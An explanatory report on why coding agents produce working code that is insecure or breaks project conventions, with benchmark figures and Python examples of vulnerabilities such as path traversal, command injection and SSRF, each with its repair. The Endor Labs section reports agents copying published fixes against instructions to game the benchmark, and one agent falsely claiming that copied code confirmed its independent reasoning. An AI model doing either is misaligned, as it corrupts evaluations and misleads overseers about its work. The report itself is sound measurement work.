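# Why coding agents write working code that breaks security rules and project conventions, and how it is detected

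## What functional tests check and what they miss

A coding agent is a language model that can read a repository (the files and change history of a software project), edit those files and run commands to complete a programming task. A user writes a request in ordinary language, such as "let people import their notes from a zip file", and the agent returns a finished change to the code. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions and carries out the actions it chooses. Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands are harnesses, and one model can run in several of them.

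Agents often write code that does what the user wanted, but that code can still be unsafe or break the project's rules. Most people check an agent's work by running the project's tests, which does little to detect either problem.

### From request to finished change

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's harness. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn. Bolin notes that the main output is usually the code the agent wrote or edited along the way, rather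 than the final message.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, acting, and verifying the result. An agent asked to "fix the failing tests" might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

The tests in that example are mostly functional tests. A functional test automatically checks that the code does what someone asked for on chosen inputs. For the note importer, it might build a small zip file, import it, and compare the resulting notes with the originals. Tests are unusually useful to an agent because it can read the results without a person's help. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, Claude stops when the work looks done, and without a check to run, it has no other signal to go by. With a check, it keeps revising its work and rerunning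 the check until it passes. A user can also install a script that blocks the agent from ending its turn while the tests fail, though Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row.

Tests are used again when the change is submitted to the project. A developer or agent usually submits work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to review before it is merged. Project owners can require tests to pass before a merge, using what GitHub's *Defining the mergeability of pull requests* calls required status checks. The same tests that guide the agent while it works can then help determine whether the project accepts the result. A fault that the tests don't catch goes uncorrected at both stages unless a person or another tool notices it.

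### An importer that works and is unsafe

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, mention a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly while letting a crafted one write outside its folder. The whole problem fits in a few lines of Python. Here is the flawed version:

```python
def import_archive(archive_path, folder):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive_path) as archive:
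        for name in archive.namelist():
            if name.endswith("/"):
                continue
            target = os.path.join(folder, name)
            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
            with open(target, "wb") as out:
                out.write(archive.read(name))
```

And with the standard repair:

```python
def import_archive(archive_path, folder):
    root = os.path.realpath(folder)
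    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive_path) as archive:
        for name in archive.namelist():
            if name.endswith("/"):
                continue
            target = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
            if os.path.commonpath([root, target]) != root:
                raise ValueError("entry lies outside the folder")
            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
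            with open(target, "wb") as out:
                out.write(archive.read(name))
```

Both versions join the destination folder to the name of each entry in the archive. An entry named `notes/todo.txt` lands where it should. But whoever made the archive chose the names, and operating systems treat `..` as the parent folder. In the flawed version, an entry named `../escaped.txt` therefore ends up one level above the destination, and repeating `../` moves it higher. An entry whose name is a full path starting with `/` is worse, because `os.path.join` then discards the destination folder.

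Developers call this flaw Zip Slip, a name the security company Snyk gave it in June 2018. Snyk's *Zip Slip Vulnerability* reports that it affected thousands of projects. It was especially common in Java, which had no central library for unpacking archives, so programmers shared hand-written snippets. An attacker can use the flaw to overwrite a program file and then wait for the system or a user to run it. Snyk also notes that ordinary archive tools don't typically let anyone add entries with such names, so the attacker has to craft the file by hand. A developer or an agent who makes a test archive with those tools therefore won't produce the input that exposes the flaw.

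The repair resolves the path to its final, canonical form before checking that it lies inside the folder. The order matters because an unresolved path can pass the check and still lead outside the folder. MITRE's *CWE-22*, a catalogue entry on this weakness, includes a program that accepts any path beginning with `/safe_dir/`, and therefore accepts `/safe_dir/../important.dat`. Deleting every `../` from the name also fails, because `.../...//` becomes `../` after the deletion. GitHub's *Arbitrary file write during tarfile extraction* includes a cruder repair that refuses any name that is absolute or contains two dots in a row. This is safer than deleting `../`, but it also refuses a harmless file named `notes..txt`.

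Sometimes the danger depends on the version of a library. Python's built-in *tarfile* module handles a related archive format. According to its documentation, the default settings since Python 3.14 refuse entries that would land outside the destination, while earlier versions by default extracted entries exactly as the archive specified. The same one-line call is therefore unsafe on an older installation and much safer on a newer one, although the documentation still warns against unpacking untrusted archives without inspecting them. A functional test with an ordinary archive passes on both.

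### Two tests for one importer

A functional test and a security test for the importer can look nearly alike. In the code below, `make_zip` is a small helper that writes an archive with the given names and contents.

```python
def test_unpacks_notes(tmp_path):                 # functional
    make_zip(tmp_path / "in.zip", {"notes/todo.txt": b"milk"})
    import_archive(tmp_path / "in.zip", tmp_path / "out")
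    assert (tmp_path / "out/notes/todo.txt").read_bytes() == b"milk"

def test_stays_in_folder(tmp_path):               # security
    make_zip(tmp_path / "in.zip", {"../escaped.txt": b"x"})
    try:
        import_archive(tmp_path / "in.zip", tmp_path / "out")
    except ValueError:
        pass
    assert not (tmp_path / "escaped.txt").exists()
```

Both importers pass the functional test, but only the repaired one passes the security test. The security test sends the running program a hostile input and checks for the harmful effect, in this case a file where none should be.

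Security tests that check what code does when it runs are harder to fool than tests that search its source text. Wu and colleagues found that many tests in an existing collection searched the source text, so a solution could sometimes pass by containing the right comments. They had experts rewrite the tests, and kept a set only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests but failed the security test, and the repaired code passed both. They also pasted the lines of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments and required this version to fail.

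In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took their tests from project histories instead. They looked for past changes in which developers had fixed a vulnerability and added tests. The added tests became the security tests, and the existing tests became the functional ones. The researchers then removed the feature from the code and had agents write it again from a request that described only what it should do. Because a test written for one fix may reject a different but equally safe solution, people checked each security test and loosened those that were too specific.

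Neither sort of test is enough alone. Wu and colleagues note that empty solutions pass security tests, and so would an importer that unpacks nothing. Security tests, like functional tests, also cover only a sample of inputs, so a pass shows that one attack failed, but others may still succeed.

Writing more functional tests in the same way would not close the gap. A program can receive an enormous range of inputs, and functional tests cover a few that resemble intended use. Vulnerabilities are usually triggered by inputs that no ordinary user would send. Wu and colleagues followed one agent, running the model Kimi-K3, as it rebuilt a Java service that imports archives containing settings in YAML, a text format. The agent read eleven files for context, wrote the 207-line class, compiled the project and wrote its own test. It also found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives and expanded its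 test from 27 checks to 33. The code passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because the YAML parser in its default mode would create any type of object named in an uploaded file. Two other models used the parser's safe mode and passed all the tests.

Researchers who study automatic program repair call a patch "plausible" if it compiles and passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to security. In one of its cases, an agent running on the older model GPT-4o-mini had to repair code that built a system command from external input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs.

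### Three kinds of rule

The archive flaw breaks a general security rule that applies to nearly any program. The usual reference for such rules is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of numbered types of software weakness maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. CWE-22 is path traversal, the failure to keep a file path inside its intended folder. Its entry gives a definition, the likely consequences, ways to prevent and detect it, and short examples of bad code. Entries form a hierarchy, and CWE-22 includes CWE-23, for relative paths such as `../escaped.txt`, and CWE-36, for absolute paths. Individual vulnerabilities in particular products are catalogued in a separate list, under CVE numbers.

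Other rules concern types and the proper use of the language. A type is a kind of value, such as a number, a text or a list. In Python, a programmer can declare that a function returns a number, but Python does not enforce the declaration when the program runs. If the function returns the text "12" instead, the program will keep running, perhaps for a long time, until other code tries to do arithmetic with it. Separate tools can check the code against its declarations, and most of them let a programmer turn off the check for a given line by adding a comment.

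The remaining kind is the convention, a rule of a project or organisation about how people write, test, document or submit code. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh and colleagues, 2026) shows a patch for Django, a widely used Python framework for websites, that passes the full test suite but breaks a written rule. Django's contributors must test for true or false with `assertIs(x, True)` or `assertIs(x, False)`, and the agent wrote `assertTrue(all(...))`. The rule exists because `assertTrue` also accepts the number 1 or any non-empty text. In this patch, though, `all(...)` can only return true or false, so both forms pass and fail in the same situations, and running the tests cannot reveal the violation.

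Some conventions apply to the commit message, the note that accompanies a saved change, rather than to the program. SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the message's first line to 71 characters. Django requires an issue number in the message, and Flask, another Python web framework, prohibits one. An agent can't infer such rules from general Python practice, so it has to find out what the project it is working on requires.

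### Where an agent could find the rule

An agent can only follow a rule it knows or can discover. Some rules are written down in public CWE entries and in the contribution guides that projects publish. Many projects also keep a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that gives agents standing instructions, and Anthropic recommends putting conventions there.

Other rules appear only in existing code or in reviewers' past objections. Suppose every database query in a project must go through one helper module, but nobody wrote that rule down. A new programmer would learn it after reading a dozen files, but an agent that reads only three may miss it. Truong and colleagues built their own test set from documentation, but they point to two others, SWE-Gate and SWE-SHIELD, that use such rules recovered from past review discussions.

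Secure code also depends on unstated policies, which are decisions that the task description leaves out. Wu and colleagues give as examples which users have permission to do something, what input the program should reject, what information it must withhold, and which addresses it should refuse to contact. In the importer example, "Let people import their notes from a zip file" doesn't settle whether guests can use the importer or only members, or whether an import can overwrite a colleague's note. The surrounding code may not settle these questions either. A competent programmer can keep a path inside its folder without asking anyone, but somebody has to decide an unstated policy. If the agent doesn't ask, however its code behaves becomes the policy by default. Nobody can write the security test until the decision has been made. Benchmarks built on past vulnerabilities get around this by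 using the decision reflected in the project's later fix.

Four patterns recur in working code and will come up for closer examination:

- Silent type errors: a value of the wrong type raises no error on the paths the tests run.
- SQL injection: the program pastes outside text into a database command, and the text can then change what the command does.
- Insecure deserialisation: the program turns untrusted data back into objects in a way that lets the data determine what it creates or runs, as in the YAML case.
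- Over-permissive CORS: the server's settings for cross-origin resource sharing, which tell a browser which other websites may read its responses, admit sites that they should keep out.

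## How often code that passes its tests is vulnerable

The note importer passed its functional test but failed its security test. To measure how often this happens, researchers give agents many tasks and run both kinds of test on the results. On tasks taken from real projects, between 60% and 90% of the working code has been vulnerable, depending on the model and the harness. The rate for ordinary code is much less certain but probably lower, because those tasks come from places where a programmer once made a security mistake.

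### Turning an old fix into a task

Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) in which agents rewrite features that once contained a vulnerability. They started with more than 20,000 commits, or saved changes, that had fixed vulnerabilities in open-source projects over ten years, and kept only those in reasonably modern Python that came with tests. For each one, a coding agent took the unsafe version from just before the fix, deleted the feature, and wrote a request for it. Using the unsafe version kept any trace of the fix out of the request.

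A request written this way can omit something that the repaired code does, so an agent could fail the security tests without having made a mistake. Zhao and colleagues therefore had another agent try to match each line of the repaired feature to something in the request. When a line had no match, they deleted a larger piece of code, wrote a new request and checked again.

Like Wu and colleagues, they ran both sets of tests on the unsafe and the repaired code to confirm that only the security tests gave different results for the two versions. They also required both sets to fail when the feature was missing.

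The version presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average feature takes 175 lines. The average task has about 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests. The security tests target the flaw that the project once had, so "secure" in these results means free of that one known vulnerability.

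The requests describe only the feature, but Zhao and colleagues added a short general reminder to consider security. A user who never mentions security might therefore get slightly worse results than they did.

### The SusVibes results

The joint pass rate, which Zhao and colleagues call SecPass, is the share of all tasks whose code passes both the functional and the security tests. The share of working solutions that are vulnerable is (*F* − *J*) / *F*, where *F* is the share of tasks with working code and *J* is the joint pass rate.

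When it ran Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent, a harness from university research, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. In other words, 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

The two figures can rank agents differently. An agent that rarely gets a feature working has a low joint pass rate even if most of its working code is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in OpenHands, solved 19.9% of the tasks and had a joint pass rate of 8.1%, below Claude's. But it had the lowest share of vulnerable code among its working solutions, 59%, of the 12 combinations of harness and model. The highest was 86%, for Claude 4 Sonnet in Claude Code.

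Comparing those shares isn't quite fair, because a weak agent may solve only the easier tasks. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the models on tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generally solved the fewest tasks, had the highest share of secure solutions on this common set, at 30.4%, compared with 22.0% for Kimi K2, 21.4% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

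One of the insecure solutions came from a task on Django's password check. Websites store passwords as hashes, scrambled values that are slow to compute on purpose, which makes guessing expensive. Simplified, the agent's version and the standard repair look like this:

```python
def verify_password(password, stored):            # flawed
    if password is None or not is_usable(stored):
        return False
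    return slow_hash_matches(password, stored)

def verify_password(password, stored):            # repaired
    if password is None or not is_usable(stored):
        slow_hash("dummy")                        # take the usual time
        return False
    return slow_hash_matches(password, stored)
```

Both versions always return the right answer. The flawed one returns it faster when an account exists but has no usable password. Django takes the usual time when an account doesn't exist, so an attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames are real and send their owners phishing messages. A functional test that checks only the returned value can't detect the difference.

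Published figures for SusVibes vary slightly. The first version, shared in December 2025, had 200 tasks. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code on 61.0% of them and code that was both working and secure on 10.5%. Many later re-runs used those 200 tasks.

### Newer models and copied fixes

Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and models have become much better at programming since then. Two groups, both connected to companies that sell security products, re-ran SusVibes on newer models in 2026.

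Endor Labs, which markets security tools for coding assistants, keeps a public leaderboard. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) described its first 13 combinations of harness and model. Some of the early scores were far above anything Zhao and colleagues had reported, so Endor examined what the agents had done. Each task came with the project's full change history, which included the later fix. Many agents looked there even though the instructions prohibited it. In one task, three commands recovered four missing methods. With SWE-agent and Claude Opus 4.6, Endor confirmed copying in 163 of 200 tasks, and the joint pass rate fell from 64% to 1.5% after correction. Neither rate is a good measure of how securely the model writes code, because it copied on all but 37 tasks.

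After Endor hid the history, some agents downloaded the repaired file from GitHub instead, and one submitted a patch that matched the official fix byte for byte.

In June, *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) described two more ways that models copied existing fixes, which Endor found after it tested Claude Opus 4.8. In one project, the workspace contained an installed copy of the finished library, and the agent printed the missing function from it. The agent then wrote that the copy confirmed its independent reasoning, although the record of its work contained no earlier draft. More often, a model had apparently memorised the fix during training. Its code reproduced long comments word for word, or gave the CVE number of a vulnerability that was not mentioned in the request. Of the 182 cases of copying that Endor confirmed, 137 involved such recall and 6 involved leftover copies in the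 workspace.

The correction changed some of the strongest results the most. The joint pass rate of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%, partly because of a repair to the scoring, which had counted failed tests without checking which ones had failed. The corrected percentages fit a total of 179 tasks, so Endor seems to count a copied fix as a failure. If so, the corrected score is a low estimate, because the model might have written secure code for some of those tasks even if it had not remembered the fix.

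The corrected scores are probably the better guide for somebody writing new code, because a new feature in a private project has no published fix to remember. Remembering a good fix is still fine in everyday work, and Compagna points out that human developers do it too.

Some of the tests had the opposite fault. Endor found 21 tasks whose security tests required the exact wording of an error message. In one, an agent blocked the attack, arguably more thoroughly than the official fix, but failed because its message was different. Endor left these tasks out of the scores, which is why the total is 179, but kept running them to detect copying, since an agent that produces the exact wording has very likely copied it.

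The table below gives results from both teams. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Source | Harness and model | Working | Working and secure | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Compagna, June 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
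| Compagna, June 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 73% |
| Compagna, June 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| Compagna, June 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |

The best joint pass rate roughly doubled, from 12.9% to 24.0%, although the two teams used different versions of the tasks. Much of the increase came from agents getting more features to work at all. The share of working solutions that were vulnerable stayed in about the same range. Small differences between rows mean little because the joint pass rate typically varied by 3.4 percentage points from run to run when Compagna repeated 20 of the tasks ten times.

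Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, did the other re-run. Checkmarx, which sells application security testing, initiated and paid for the study, but Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* states that the researchers kept full control over the design and conclusions. Kabanov tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks drawn from SusVibes and from CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83–95% of the tasks, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation. Only 24–36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw.

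Checkmarx describes that last result as 24% to 36% of the *working* code, which would put the joint pass rate between about 20% and 34%. The difference in wording matters little in practice. Lagonsin reports that two-thirds to three-quarters of the working answers contained the weakness, which is close to Endor's figures for the same generation of models.

In Kabanov's study, models also reproduced known flaws whose details had been public before the models were trained, so training on discussion of a vulnerability doesn't reliably stop a model from reproducing it.

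Both re-runs date from the first half or middle of 2026 and don't cover the newest models.

### Tests on short pieces of code

BaxBench, the forerunner of AutoBaxBench, isn't built from a project's history, so it has no old fix to leak. According to Zhao and colleagues, it combines descriptions of server applications with popular frameworks in several programming languages. Functional tests and expert-designed attacks check the resulting program. It covers 13 CWE types, far fewer than SusVibes, and the agent doesn't have to fit its code into an existing project.

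The longest series of measurements comes from Veracode, which sells a security scanner. Its method, described in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), is simpler. Each of the 80 tasks is a single function with part of its body replaced by a comment describing what the missing code should do. The model fills the gap, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result for one of four weaknesses. Each weakness has five tasks in each of four languages, and the instructions don't mention security.

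These results are narrower than a joint pass rate. Veracode checks that the code compiles but runs no functional tests, and it tests models without a harness. A model given only one function also can't determine whether another part of the program has already cleaned the data, while an agent could check.

In its first report, in July 2025, Veracode (2025) found a security flaw in 45% of cases, so 55% passed. The average pass rate was still about 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% that summer. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced that it had risen to 62%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol had tied for first place at 73%.

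Some of the rise could come from a different selection of models, since Veracode tested 18 in October and 11 in the summer, as Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. The top score has hardly moved in a year. Veracode's announcement gives 68% as the previous record, but GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72% in Veracode's October 2025 tests (Veracode, 2025).

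Vonk also couldn't reconcile the 62% with the scores for the four weaknesses, which average only about 50%. The summer report had a similar mismatch. Its headline figure was the plain average of the 11 new models, while its charts by weakness included models going back to 2023. If Veracode did the same in October, that could explain the gap, because older models would lower the scores for each weakness and hide recent improvement.

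Even so, the breakdown shows that an average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Models passed 83.7% of the tasks that risked SQL injection, but only 12.6% of those that risked log injection, in which unfiltered outside text gets into a program's log. The same models would look fairly safe on a benchmark made only of SQL tasks.

### Applications that people use

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined finished applications, because benchmarks can't show what reaches the public. In vibe coding, a user describes what an application should do and leaves nearly all the design and programming to an agent. Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable, a website for building applications, leave in a project. They kept projects that an agent had started and in which agents had written at least 90% of both the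 commits and the code. That left 9,041 applications, of which 984 were web applications open to the public. They picked 200 of those at random.

Four AI auditors (two agents, each run with two sets of security instructions) checked every application and filed 11,150 reports in total. Removing duplicates and faults that no agent had introduced left 2,125. Another agent then traced each remaining report through the code and tried a harmless probe on the live site. Two of the researchers checked the cases that survived and counted one as a vulnerability only if both thought an attacker could exploit it, which left 1,186.

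Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. Half of the affected applications had six or more, and Deng and colleagues rated about two-thirds of all the vulnerabilities as high or critical. The most common type, broken access control, affected 64% of the applications. It occurs when a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or do something. One healthcare site exposed a large volume of customer information this way.

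The search was thorough. Two outside security researchers examined 20 applications without seeing the reports and found nothing the auditors had missed. The auditors also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a practice application.

Some flaws of this kind also get official records. CVE-2025-48757, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, covers Lovable-generated websites whose database rules let anyone read users' data without logging in.

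The 91% isn't comparable with the SusVibes figures, because an application contains many features and a mistake in any of them makes it vulnerable. Suppose that every change to an application had a 10% chance of introducing a vulnerability, independently of the others. After 25 changes, the chance of having at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. About 64% of the 9,041 projects had at least 25 commits. Real mistakes aren't independent, and later changes can remove them, but a modest rate per change could still leave nearly all applications with at least one vulnerability.

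### Do the rates apply to ordinary code?

Much of what agents write, such as a change to a button's colour or a correction to a total, offers little opportunity to create a vulnerability. SusVibes consists entirely of features where somebody did create one, so its rates apply to that kind of work and can't be read as the share of all agent-written changes that are dangerous. Veracode's tasks have a similar bias, since each was designed to have both a safe and an unsafe solution.

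The best-known older figure also comes from prompts that targeted particular CWE weaknesses, as Deng and colleagues note. In 2021, researchers at New York University found that about 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, then a tool for completing code as a programmer typed, was vulnerable. AppSec Santa (2026), a website about security testing, gave six newer models 89 everyday requests, such as building a login form or handling an uploaded file. About one in four of the 534 results had a confirmed vulnerability. One would expect a lower rate from less targeted tasks, but changes in the models may also have contributed, and code for forms and uploads is still riskier than most.

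An experiment by Deng and colleagues gives some idea of how strongly selection can matter. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities they had found, restored each project to its state before the mistake and asked an agent for the same functionality again. With a short request and a mid-range model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the vulnerability came back in 54 of 210 runs, or 26%. An agent had made the mistake in all 70 original cases, because the researchers had selected them for that reason. Some of the drop may come from a better model, but some comes from selecting failures and trying again. The results also varied by chance, with three identical runs disagreeing 22% of the time across the experiment's eight combinations of model, harness and request.

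The way SusVibes selects its tasks also makes it hard to compare agents with people. Human programmers wrote the vulnerable original of every feature in the benchmark, so by construction none of their originals pass both the functional and security tests. An agent's score of 24% therefore doesn't show that it outperforms programmers in general, who also wrote many safe features that never became tasks. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a new group of programmers for comparison.

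The comparison with human-written code is also weak for finished applications, because Deng and colleagues had no control group of applications written by people. They cite figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security, in which broken access control affects 3.74% of applications, against 64% in their own sample. But OWASP's data cover different kinds of software and come from different detection methods, and Deng and colleagues warn against a direct comparison. Four AI auditors and two human experts might also find many vulnerabilities in small applications that people wrote in a hurry.

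A fair comparison would give the same requests to programmers who had never seen the later fixes, and then run the same hidden tests on their code.

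## Which weaknesses agents avoid and which they leave in

Reviewers can't tell from an overall rate where to look. The most detailed breakdown by type of weakness comes from the Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench), released by Wu and colleagues in October 2026 and the source of the earlier YAML example. In their results, agents do best at protecting a program's memory and almost never limit what a server may fetch or reveal.

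### One vulnerability, three tasks

LSCBench starts from 150 vulnerabilities, of which 115 come from public CVE records. Five security experts built the other 35 as Java applications, based on flaws in their own companies' code. For the public ones, Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and fixes that touched many lines and files, so the tasks are probably harder than a random sample of past flaws. Like the SusVibes tasks, they all come from code where someone once made a mistake.

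Each vulnerability becomes three tasks, for a total of 450. The function task blanks out only the functions the fix changed, typically 94 lines. The file task removes every file the fix touched, typically 480 lines. The repository task removes the whole project if it has fewer than 8,000 lines. In a larger project, it removes the affected files and usually some of the code around them, up to about 8,000 lines.

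The agent then gets a description of what the missing code should do, with no mention of security. Wu and colleagues deleted the change history and leftover copies of the code, and cut off network access. This blocks the ways of getting a published fix that Compagna found in SusVibes, except for the model's own memory. One of the six models, Qwen3.8-Max, also helped write the tests and descriptions. It finished third, so any advantage was probably small.

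Each model tried every task once. GPT-5.6-Sol ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

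The last column uses the same formula as for SusVibes. For GPT-5.6-Sol, that is (89.1 − 24.7) / 89.1, or 72%. Counting only the 271 tasks that all six models got working hardly changes the share for any model, so the weaker models didn't gain much by solving only easier tasks.

A model that writes secure code for one version of a task often fails another. Claude Fable 5 wrote working and secure code at all three sizes for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities, and Kimi-K3 did so for three.

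### Eight families of weakness

Wu and colleagues grouped the 24 CWE types in their benchmark into eight families by what the defence against them has to do. The figures below pool all six models.

| Family | What goes wrong | Vulnerabilities | Working and secure | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program uses memory outside the space set aside for it, or after giving that space back | 24 | 34.3% | 56% |
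| Path and file handling | A file name leads outside its folder, or a user uploads a dangerous kind of file | 24 | 24.3% | 73% |
| Injection | Outside text becomes part of a command, a database query, a web page or program code | 40 | 23.9% | 72% |
| Deserialisation | Untrusted data chooses which objects the program creates | 7 | 19.0% | 80% |
| Access control | The program doesn't properly check who is making a request or what they may do | 24 | 18.3% | 80% |
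| Input validation and limits | The program accepts values it should reject, or lets a user exhaust its resources | 16 | 14.6% | 83% |
| Server-side request forgery | An outsider makes the server fetch an address that the outsider chose | 7 | 2.4% | 97% |
| Information exposure | The program reveals data to people who shouldn't see it | 8 | 0.7% | 99% |

The last two rates represent three successes in 126 attempts and one in 144. Those attempts covered only 15 vulnerabilities in total, but the top and bottom of the ranking are the same for every model.

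Some apparent differences between programming languages come from this ordering. Agents wrote working and secure code on 30.0% of the C tasks and 10.4% of the PHP tasks, but nearly all the C tasks concern memory safety, where agents do best. The PHP tasks are mostly about injection, file handling and access control. The gap is therefore not evidence that moving a project from PHP to C makes an agent's code safer.

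### Local checks and unstated policies

Wu and colleagues explain the order by where a programmer would learn that a defence is needed. Some defences are local checks that the code at hand clearly requires, and a careful programmer includes them without thinking about attackers. Others depend on an unstated policy, such as which addresses a server should refuse to contact.

One of the local cases comes from libheif, a library for reading images. An image file can define a picture by referring to other pictures, and a crafted file can leave the list of references empty. Code that takes the first item without checking reads memory it shouldn't. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a loop that stops when the list is empty, though the record of its work contains no mention of an attack. Four other models also guarded against the empty list. GPT-5.6-Sol's code didn't. It was structured like the original vulnerable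 version and crashed on every malformed file.

Another case concerns a Java service that attaches disks by running the system command `mount`. In Python, the flaw and its repair would look like this:

```python
subprocess.run(f"mount {source} {target}", shell=True)    # flawed
subprocess.run(["mount", source, target])                 # repaired
```

Suppose the source path is saved as `/data; echo hello`. In the flawed version, a shell reads the whole line, treats the semicolon as the end of one command and runs the rest as another. The repaired version passes the command as a list of arguments without using a shell, so `mount` receives the whole path as a single argument and fails harmlessly. Four of the six models passed a list. Claude Fable 5 explained in its notes that this was to prevent injection, although the task never mentioned it.

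Server-side request forgery is different because the repair needs information that isn't in the function. MITRE's *CWE-918* illustrates it with a short PHP program, which in Python comes to this:

```python
def fetch(url):                                    # flawed
    return requests.get(url).text

ALLOWED = {"https://example.com/data.json",
           "https://api.example.com/info"}

def fetch(url):                                    # repaired
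    if url not in ALLOWED:
        raise ValueError("address not allowed")
    return requests.get(url, allow_redirects=False).text
```

A server can often reach internal pages that outsiders can't, and the flawed version lets outsiders read those pages through the server. The fix takes a few lines, but someone has to decide what belongs in `ALLOWED`. If the server must contact any address, MITRE suggests blocking the private ones but warns that attackers can often get around such a blocklist.

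LocalAI is a program for running AI models. In the LSCBench example, all six models rebuilt a part of it that fetches the contents of any address a user gives. An address that starts with `file://` points to a file on the server's own disk. Every model's code would read any such file, including the server's list of user accounts. The official fix adds a check that the file is inside LocalAI's model folder.

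The information-exposure example comes from syft, a tool that lists the components of software. Its settings include a password, and the agents had to write the labels that control which settings appear in its reports. GLM-5.3 followed the project's convention and labelled the password like the neighbouring settings, which introduced a vulnerability because the password then appeared in the reports. The other five models chose the same labels.

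In one case from *SecProbe* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a correct local check but left out a policy. It had to secure a service that reads files from a restricted store. Its code refused paths that led outside the folder but kept an exception for callers whose names began with `public-`, so an unregistered caller named `public-guest` could read a restricted file.

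### How well the distinction fits

The distinction fits the two ends of the table much better than the middle. Even among injection weaknesses, the share of code that was both working and secure ranged from 34.7% for operating-system command injection to 19.4% for SQL injection and 4.9% for code injection, in which the program runs outside text as part of its own code. Refusing to run untrusted text looks like a local decision, yet agents did almost as badly on code injection as on request forgery. Perhaps some of the features had to run something the user supplied, such as a formula or a template, so someone had to decide what to permit. That would make code injection partly a matter of policy too, but Wu and colleagues don't test this.

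The deserialisation results also fit poorly with their interpretation. Choosing a parser's safe mode is a very local defence, yet agents got it right about as rarely as they got access control right.

The policies at the bottom were not always hard to guess. The setting in syft was called a password, and few programmers would need instructions to keep a password out of a published report. In LocalAI, the missing line was the same kind of check that protects the note importer from path traversal. In both cases, the models had enough information to suspect a problem. A policy is "unstated" if the task left it out, even if a competent programmer would not have had to ask about it.

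### Larger tasks, more steps and second models

The share of working code that was secure did not fall much for any model between the function tasks and the larger repository tasks, and it rose considerably for GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol got fewer of the repository tasks working, but its joint pass rate still rose from 20.0% on function tasks to 30.7% on repository tasks.

The share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved with code that was both working and secure fell from 22.7% on small tasks to 16.0% on large ones, although Wu and colleagues describe this rate as flat or rising for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also produced working code for far fewer of the large tasks, and the secure share of its working solutions barely changed, from 27% to 26%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a small gap steers the agent towards the original, vulnerable design, while an agent that writes a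 whole module can choose its own.

Taking more steps didn't help either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and had the highest joint pass rate, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many. For the same model and task size, secure solutions usually took about as long as vulnerable ones. Kimi-K3, for example, ran 33 checks on the YAML importer, but all of them used well-formed or accidentally damaged input.

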